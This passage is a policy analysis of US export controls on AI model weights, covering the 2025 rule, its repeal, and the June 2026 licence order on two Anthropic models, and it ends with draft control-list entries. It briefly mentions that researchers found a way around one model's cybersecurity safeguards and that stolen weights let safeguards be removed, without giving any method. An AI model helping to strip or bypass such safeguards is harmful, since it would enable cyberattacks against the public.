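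Companies from those places could receive weights without applying for a licence, under a new exception called License Exception AIA ("Artificial Intelligence Authorization"). It covered their facilities at home and in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because the exception also depended on where a company was headquartered, a Brazilian company could not use it to receive weights in Japan, although a Japanese company could use it in Brazil.

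The list left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, and 24 of Wassenaar's 42. BIS had chosen places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Those governments did not have to control weights themselves. Any country could qualify for the 2024 exception for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment by changing its own law, but only Washington could add a country to the list for weights.

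Permanent employees of any nationality could access model weights without a deemed-export licence if their company was from a listed country. BIS also imposed no new restrictions on access through an API.

The exception depended on where the weights would be stored. The facility had to meet the strictest US government standard for civilian cloud services, and an independent assessor had to certify this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the facility needed guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country could enter only with an escort. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these conditions.

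The network conditions required the weights to be on machines that no other organisation used. To make theft slow enough for somebody to notice, the operator also had to work out the data rate each connection needed for its legitimate purpose and cap it at that rate. If somebody could still extract the whole file within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

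### A French model trained on American chips

The rule also applied to weights made outside the United States. A "foreign direct product" rule extends American export law to certain foreign-made items produced with American technology or equipment. BIS wrote a new one for weights, covering those that a data centre abroad produced with advanced chips or servers subject to American export law. The weights remained covered even if the owner later fine-tuned the model on other machines.

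Suppose a French company trains a closed model in a data centre near Paris, using 3 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips. The model is stronger than any open one. The entry describes it, and the chips bring it under American jurisdiction, even though no American has worked on it. The table shows what the company could have done with the weights if BIS had enforced the rule.

| What the French company wants to do | Result under the January 2025 rule |
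|---|---|
| Send the weights to a German company in Germany | No licence, if storage is secure |
| Copy them to its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates | No licence, if storage is secure |
| Sell them to an Emirati company | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Sell them to the Emirati company's French subsidiary | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Sell them to a Polish company | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
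| Let the Polish company use the model through an API | No licence |
| Publish them for anyone to download | No licence |

The American rule would have applied to the Polish sale even though both countries are NATO allies of the United States. Both are also in the EU's single market, where most dual-use items move freely, and EU law does not list the model as a dual-use item anyway. The rule would also have covered the sale to the French subsidiary, which would not have crossed a border, because American rules cover transfers within a foreign country.

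American officials could not have inspected the servers without help from the French government. Their leverage would have come mostly from the company's need for more chips, since it risked losing access to the hardware for its next model if it ignored the rule.

The rule also affected some business inside the United States. For example, if an American cloud provider trained a covered model for a Singaporean company's U.S. subsidiary, giving the subsidiary the weights was not an export. But BIS warned that the subsidiary might well send them to its parent, and told the provider to ask about this first.

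### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS argued for controlling weights partly because a thief or hostile state would find them hard to recreate. Much of the code and design behind a large model is public or can be worked out, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone with the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Even one leak could be permanent, and BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that would keep the model's full abilities after obtaining a copy.

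BIS based its threshold of 10^26 operations on a forecast. It acknowledged that models below the threshold had already shown worrying abilities, but these were stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS wanted those models to spread in stages, so that people would have time to understand each generation and develop safety measures before its weights were available everywhere. It also wanted American companies to stay ahead, and accepted that they would need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

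Open weights were the weakest point in this reasoning, because anyone can copy them and remove their safeguards. BIS answered that no known open model had reached the threshold, that the best open models were behind the best closed ones, and that researchers and small companies benefited from open models. All three points were reasonable in January 2025, but the exemption had no upper limit, so the entry would not have applied even to a far more dangerous open model published the next day.

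Most of the public opposition was about chips. The rule capped how much computing power most countries could buy, and countries not on the allied list each faced a default limit of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips until the end of 2027. Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it came out, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned that it restricted chip sales to some EU countries but not others. They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

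The weights control attracted much less protest, probably because it would have affected few companies. Developers of closed models rarely sell the weights, and the exception let them use their own servers in most of the world. Some critics objected on principle. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), Michael Gayed, an investment writer, calls the control an attempt to police "mathematical weights stored on servers across the globe". He adds that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with other countries' chip suppliers, but he gives no examples. Any such talks would have been about hardware.

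### From non-enforcement to deletion

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace it. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that he wanted to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The firm also expected the administration to use any new restrictions as leverage in trade talks.

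The new administration still supported export controls in general. On the same day, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export rules, a claim at least as sweeping as anything in the rule it was abandoning.

The May 2025 announcement did not repeal the regulation, so entry 4E091 stayed on the list. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had described that rule as rescinding "portions" of the 2025 framework. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that Congress could review.

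On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its blanket instruction not to enforce the 2025 rule. Congress could then have voted to overturn the instruction. The law firm Pillsbury notes that BIS had not submitted it. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, but GAO found that the instruction had removed companies' obligations in practice. GAO also confirmed that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it. Model weights were therefore still on the government's export control list when it restricted two named Anthropic models a month later, but it used other powers to do so.

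The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed 4E091 along with most of the 2025 framework. According to Gayed, it also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights, the exception for companies from allied countries, the warning to cloud providers and the definition of "model weights". The entry had been in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it.

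No new control on weights took its place. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That equals 2,500 chips at 4,800 units each, the level at which a chip falls under the American chip entry on performance alone. Suppliers also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. BIS (2026) refers only to chips and servers in its announcement.

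These measures can make it harder for a Chinese company to train a model in a rented data centre abroad, but they do not stop an American developer from sending finished weights there. Until November, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. To control weights, the United States again relies on its end-use controls and its power to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still revise it.

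### How much did slow consensus matter?

Deadlock in Wassenaar could explain the 2025 entry. Russia had been blocking controls on new technologies, and even an uncontested proposal made in March 2025 would not have reached EU law until November 2026. BIS expected the models it was worried about to arrive well before then, so an American official who wanted a control on weights in early 2025 had good reason not to wait for 41 other governments.

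But there is little evidence that BIS tried the multilateral route or planned to take it later. Its long explanation of the rule does not discuss Wassenaar. It based the entry on its general powers to list items and require licences, not on the emerging-technology section of the 2018 act, which would have obliged the State Department to propose the control to a regime. BIS also chose a permanent entry, although it had a temporary series designed for acting first and negotiating afterwards, which it had used for the satellite software. The rule quotes the act on the need to focus controls on "core technologies" but omits the start of the same sentence, which says that multilateral controls are the most effective.

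Faster consensus would not have given BIS what it wanted, because Wassenaar leaves licensing to each member. If all 42 had adopted 4E091 overnight, the French authorities would still have decided whether a French company could sell its model to the Emirates, and might well have approved the sale. The American rule gave that decision to the US government, with American storage standards attached.

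The United States could try to control model weights by itself because its technology is in almost every large AI data centre. For chipmaking equipment, Washington needed the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, because their companies could have supplied whatever American ones were forbidden to sell. For the quantum and 3D-printing controls of 2024, it offered allies an incentive to write matching laws. For weights, it could regulate foreign developers through their chips without other governments' agreement. These few cases cannot prove that market power determines whether the United States consults its allies, but they fit that explanation better than one based on Wassenaar's speed, since Wassenaar was equally slow in all of them.

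Market power made the rule possible, but it doesn't explain why BIS dropped it. Between January and May 2025, Russia stayed in Wassenaar and American chips stayed as dominant as before, but the government in Washington changed. The new government thought the rule would drive customers away from American companies, and preferred to spread American technology among friendly countries on terms it could negotiate with each of them. Its later decisions on chips follow the same preference. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the treatment of some chips bound for China, and the November rule favours American companies in five countries where others need licences.

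Slow consensus is therefore best seen as a background condition that removed one reason to consult allies. American control over chips made consultation unnecessary, and the preferences of two administrations determined what happened. Acting alone also made the control easy to undo. If Washington repealed its entry on quantum computers, exporters in the EU and Britain would still need licences under their own laws. But no ally had written an entry for model weights, so when BIS deleted 4E091, no known list entry for them remained.

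## What happened when the United States restricted named models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Before this order, nobody had enforced export controls to stop people from using an AI model.

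### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The government acted after learning that researchers at another company had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

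The order was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a specific export needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required an individual licence "until further notice" for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. The restrictions also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

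Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but it probably came back first because officials knew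 who would be using it.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming work more often.

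### Two accounts of the same warning

The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks also said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official called the company's conduct "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

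Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It reported that several less capable models, including some from other developers, could find the same software flaws. The company argued that developers could hardly release new models if the government recalled every model with such a weakness. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process for using it.

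Both accounts could be partly right, because the administration complained mainly about how Anthropic reacted, while Anthropic mainly argued that the danger was small. Anthropic produced the published comparison with other models itself and had an obvious interest in the result. No full record of the company's exchanges with officials before the letter seems to be public.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide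 order, but the government has not published an evaluation that would resolve the question.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had already broken with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But officials were also worried about OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 model, which OpenAI limited to a small group of vetted partners that same month at the government's request. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not receive an order like Anthropic's.

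### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. One comes from the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the section's procedure for identifying such technologies, and on what basis officials could skip it. Rep. Liccardo's office published their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

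Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. Is-informed letters, unlike decisions on licence applications, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may justify skipping the review for is-informed letters in general, but it does not settle what the section on emerging technologies requires. The word "interim" suggests that officials may act first and complete the procedure afterwards. That procedure leads to a proposal to an export control regime, but the order ended within weeks, and no such proposal is known.

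The other power is a rule on military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item under its jurisdiction, listed or not, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk.

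The order applied to every foreign person in every country, although the rule behind it lists specific countries. Foreign persons included anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. A Canadian who uses Fable 5 to draft contracts is unlikely to be a source of military intelligence for China. Officials could reply that a Chinese intelligence service can open an account through a Canadian company, and that the rule covers diversion through third parties. Such diversion is a real problem for any remote service, but almost anything sold online can be diverted. If that risk justified a worldwide ban, the rule's list of countries would mean very little. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule this way.

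Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the regulations might not have applied to Anthropic at all, because they exempt widely disseminated software. This defence looks weak because, although many people used Fable 5, Anthropic never distributed the model and kept its weights on guarded servers.

### What exactly needed a licence?

Export controls apply to items, so the government had to be controlling an item that Anthropic could export. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguished three possibilities for what that item was.

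| Possible object of control | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees with access to the file, and anyone abroad who might receive it | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers from the model | Foreign users who ask for them | Lutnick's letter named the models, not a type of answer |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS had long said that remote use of software is not an export |

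Model weights fit export control law best because they are an item a company can send abroad or show to someone. But a control on weights alone would not have affected customers. It would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the weights, and some of those researchers might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

A control on answers would have been closer to the government's worry, since instructions for a cyberattack could be controlled technology. It would also have avoided any argument about whether Anthropic had released something to the user. However, Harvard Law Review points out that the letter required a licence for the models, whatever the user asked, and did not specify which controlled items the answers might help someone make. Also, an answer the model has not yet written is at most something a user might obtain later.

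The government seems to have treated the model itself as the item. In the legal sense, technology is always technology for something else, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify what that was. BIS did not need to find a match on its control list, because the military-intelligence rule also covers unlisted items, but it still needed to say what the model was technology for. Hacking software is the obvious candidate, but a general-purpose model fits that description poorly, for the same reasons that probably keep it out of the intrusion-software entries.

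If BIS had classified Fable 5 as software rather than technology, it would not have had to name the product the model was necessary for, but it would have struggled to justify the part of the order that applied to foreigners in the United States. The American deemed-export rule covers the release of technology and source code to foreigners inside the country. It does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a running model resembles more than it resembles source code.

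The list entry for weights, 4E091, would not have supported the order either, because the 2025 rule left access through an API alone.

### Does remote use count as an export?

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a foreigner's remote use of software on an American server is not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this holds only if users cannot download the software and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Most users of Fable 5 fit that description. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

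A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. It explains that potential access to a technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology to anyone.

The government's best reply would have been to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If a customer can copy much of a model's ability by asking enough questions, remote use does transfer something valuable. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison seems right for a customer who sends a few dozen questions a day, but it is less convincing for one who sends millions to train a competing model. An order limited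 to such large-scale copying would have been easier to defend.

Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked power over remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill was still pending in June. The bill is fairly good evidence of that view but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

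BIS's actions since then have been mixed. Its November 2026 rule regulates remote use of chips only through their suppliers. That would be an indirect method if BIS were confident that remote use was itself an export. But Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals involving remote access. BIS may therefore be moving away from its old opinions without having withdrawn them.

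Other American laws would not have solved the problem easily. The Treasury Department's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so sanctions law is better suited to restricting remote use. But the emergency powers act that authorizes those sanctions does not allow controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

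The order was therefore easiest to justify for foreign employees who could open the weights file and hardest to justify for foreign customers who typed questions into a website, but it mostly affected customers.

### The Legion lawsuit

A customer, rather than Anthropic, challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company accused the government of exceeding its powers under the 2018 act and other laws.

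Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected as informational materials. This was probably not its strongest argument, because the emergency powers act provides that protection and Lutnick had relied on the 2018 act. BIS's own statements gave much more support to the argument that remote use is not an export.

No judge decided either point. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains undecided. Another order could easily end without a ruling too, since a developer that wants its product back has good reason to negotiate, and a settlement within a few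 weeks leaves a court little time to decide.

### How allies reacted

Users in allied countries lost access to the models at the same time as everyone else, with no transition period. Axios reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says the decision angered Europeans and hurt people who defend computer systems, although Washington had meant to stop attackers.

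The order made no exception for close partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users still counted as foreign persons. Under the 2025 rule, companies from 18 allied countries and territories could have received the weights and stored them securely. The June 2026 order required Anthropic to have a licence before those companies could query either model.

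Allied governments said little in public. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four AI Regulatory Tracks in 35 Days* (2026) reports that Japan's finance ministry formally asked the US government to explain the order. The article is second-hand and neither government seems to have publicly confirmed the request, so it is not established.

The same article describes a draft revision of Japan's national AI plan, released on 19 June, which named Claude Mythos as a reason to expect more serious cyberattacks. The draft proposed security evaluations of frontier models and closer cooperation with foreign governments and developers. It suggests that the Japanese government already shared some of the US government's concern about these models, since officials are very unlikely to have written it in response to the 12 June order, only a week earlier. That shared concern would have given the two governments something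 to discuss before the order.

The shutdown also strengthened the argument for domestic models. Japan's digital minister had warned in May about the risk of becoming an "AI colony", according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and governments worried about dependence can now point to a real case. However, a domestic model only helps if it is good enough to replace the American one, and its developer may still need American chips to train the next version. An open-weight model gives more immediate protection because nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their stronger appeal was awkward for Washington. CEPA writes that Chinese competitors gained ground during the episode.

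Even after the controls were lifted, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations as of 30 June, and was still coordinating with the US government on access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The law no longer required a licence, but the government still had a say in which allied organisations could use the model. Anthropic's promise to work with officials on future releases could have a similar effect, and allied governments have no formal role in that arrangement.

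### What had followed by December 2026

By 5 December BIS had published no general rule on exporting or giving access to AI models. The main public framework was still an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Developers could also work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

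The scheme is voluntary, but officials have made clear that they might restrict the models of a company that stays out. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He expected the government to write more rules on model releases, though he doubted that more regulation meant more security. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

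Mayer Brown had suggested a more orderly approach, in which BIS could identify the technical features that made a model worrying and publish a control in the temporary series it once used for satellite-image software. Developers would then know whether their models were covered. BIS does not appear to have taken up the idea, and its November rule added no control on models.

Other developers may have received undisclosed letters. Is-informed letters are confidential, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it. The four House members asked whether the department had sent similar letters to other companies, but it does not seem to have answered publicly.

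Allies had no standing arrangement to protect them from another sudden loss of access. No published licence exception or list of trusted governments had replaced the one in the 2025 rule. The closest substitute was the annex to Lutnick's second letter, which approved a set of organisations that Anthropic described as American.

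## What would a workable list entry for model weights look like?

The most workable entry today would cover models trained for one sensitive job, such as searching a large database of faces. Officials could write it in existing control-list language, and exporters could tell whether it applied to them. An entry for general-purpose models is much harder to write, because training computation is easy to count but a poor guide to what a model can do, and tests of ability go out of date within months. Published Chinese models also limit the effect of such an entry, probably to a delay of three to seven months.

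### Four possible drafts

For general-purpose models, governments could set a control threshold based on training computation or tested ability. They could instead list only specialised models, or leave weights off the lists and widen their controls on end uses. The wording below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

A compute clause would resemble the American entry of 2025:

> Parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, including any later training.

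A capability clause needs a particular ability to test, and hacking is the one that governments have tested most publicly:

> Parameters of an AI model that, with its safeguards switched off, scores 50 per cent or more on an exploit-development test approved by the participating states.

A specialised-model clause would name the job:

> Parameters trained or modified to identify people by searching a database of more than one million faces, or to perform a controlled function of listed sonar equipment, with or without the code that runs them.

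An end-use clause belongs in national law, not on a common list, and would need official guidance to go with it:

> An exporter needs a licence to export the parameters of any AI model if it knows, or the authority has told it, that the armed forces, police or intelligence services of a country listed in the annex will use them.

The table applies each draft to the three models from the discussion of Wassenaar's list: a closed general-purpose model sent to a data centre abroad, the same weights published for anyone to download, and a network that recognises submarines for a military sonar.

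| Draft | Who could check compliance | Closed general model | Same weights, published | Sonar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer, from its training records; auditors, from chip use and cloud bills | Licence if training reached 10^26 operations | No licence | No change; the Munitions List already covers it |
| Capability | A government testing institute, with the developer's help | Licence if it scores 50 per cent | No licence | No change |
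| Specialised model | The developer, from its design documents and training data | No licence | No licence | Licence, even for an update that contains only weights |
| End use | The developer, from what it knows about the customer; the authority, from intelligence | Licence only for a user in the annex | No licence in practice, since publication has no particular customer | No change, but a civilian version would need a licence if a navy in the annex bought it |

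### What a count of training operations misses

The compute clause is the easiest to comply with. BIS noted in 2025 that developers set a "compute budget" before training begins, so a company would know months ahead whether it would need a licence. BIS called training computation a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures if any appeared. It also cited a consensus that more computation produces a better model "given a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing their architectures and training methods.

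The proxy can miss leading models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. By these estimates, the clause would have missed GPT-5. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and built R1 on it. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, within days of the American rule. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 scored as high as a closed model released only 130 days earlier.

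R1 is strong partly because it uses computation at run time to reason at length before it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the ways around compute thresholds. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold saving would put the model well below the threshold.

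Run-time computation is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These are costs of running a model, so they do not show that the computation needed for training falls at the same rate, and part of the drop may come from competition between companies. But if the trend held for the 20.5 months that an uncontested proposal takes to become EU law, the same budget would buy about 80 times as many answers of a given quality. A user could spend that budget on extra attempts with a model too small for the clause to cover.

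A list entry has to describe the weights file as it is on the day of export. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time computation in any measure of a model's performance. That makes sense for researchers, but an exporter cannot know how much computation a foreign recipient will later use to run the model.

Distillation creates a further gap, because the smaller model needs far less training. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The American entry sometimes added the large model's operations to the small model's total. But a company that buys answers through an API usually doesn't know how many operations went into the model that produced them. It could also have divided its purchases among a dozen models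 and kept each model's share below the 10 per cent at which the American rule applied.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, along with many that nobody worries about. Even researchers sympathetic to compute thresholds see them as only part of a solution. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues want capability evaluations alongside thresholds, and that Erben and colleagues, who offer the most detailed defence of the EU AI Act's threshold, leave run-time enforcement as an open problem. Governments can still use a count of operations to decide which models to look at first.

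### What a test of ability misses

Governments have shown that they can test a model's abilities quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. By 24 July, the British and American government testing institutes had made public their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model significantly below the frontier. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, on a test using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A threshold of 50 per cent would have fallen between Kimi K3's score and the American average.

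Different tests give different answers, however. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Raschka finds a gap of only about three months on general ability. Researchers can tolerate these differences, but an exporter that faces criminal penalties needs to know which test applies.

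High scores don't guarantee that a model can do useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its capability index, yet neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on real tasks. Epoch also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single set of benchmarks can compare models over time, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

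Models also outgrow tests quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a British simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest exercise in every completed run. The network in that exercise had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. If members had built a clause around the April exercise, they would already need a harder one to tell the leading models apart, and would have to agree on it by consensus.

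A model's ability can improve after export without any change to its weights. Ansari points out that much of what an AI agent can do comes from the software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A file that failed the test in June might pass in December with better software. The exporter could retest the model before each new transfer, but the June recipient would already have a copy.

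If governments publish the test questions, developers can train their models on them and attackers can study the flaws, but if the questions stay secret, exporters can't check their own models. The institute ran its December tests with safeguards disabled, and a foreign authority would normally need the developer's help to do that with a closed model. The authority might not know the model exists, since developers often use new models internally before releasing them. A developer that wanted to avoid a licence would also have good reason to submit a weakened version.

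### Naming the job or the customer

The specialised-model clause avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to measure general ability. In his SIPRI analysis, Brockmann suggests new Wassenaar or EU entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition systems, with parameters that would make it easier to classify training data and models. A vendor can state the size of a searchable database. The illustrative threshold of one million faces excludes phone unlocking, which compares a face only with the owner's. The words "with or without the code" would also settle the dispute over sonar updates that contain only weights.

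The main gap is that the buyer can specialise the model after importing it. A security ministry could import a general vision model without a licence, then fine-tune it at home on its own police photographs. The clause would cover the fine-tuned model, but the ministry would already have it.

An end-use clause would cover the sale to that ministry if its country were in the annex. Britain's military end-use control already works much like this for embargoed destinations. Brockmann recommends extending such controls to other destinations and users that pose a high risk of a model being diverted or used in grave human rights violations. He also wants governments to specify which uses should trigger a control, and gives integration into fully autonomous weapons as an example.

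Governments would have to make difficult choices before writing that guidance. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty has criteria for assessing the risk of serious human rights violations from conventional weapons, but no agreement specifies which military uses of AI are too dangerous. Officials could still publish worked examples without waiting for a treaty or a Wassenaar decision. One example could explain whether a model fine-tuned for a command post counts as "specially designed".

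End-use controls would do little to protect weights that a developer sends to its own data centre in a country with poor security, because officials worry about later theft by someone who is not a customer.

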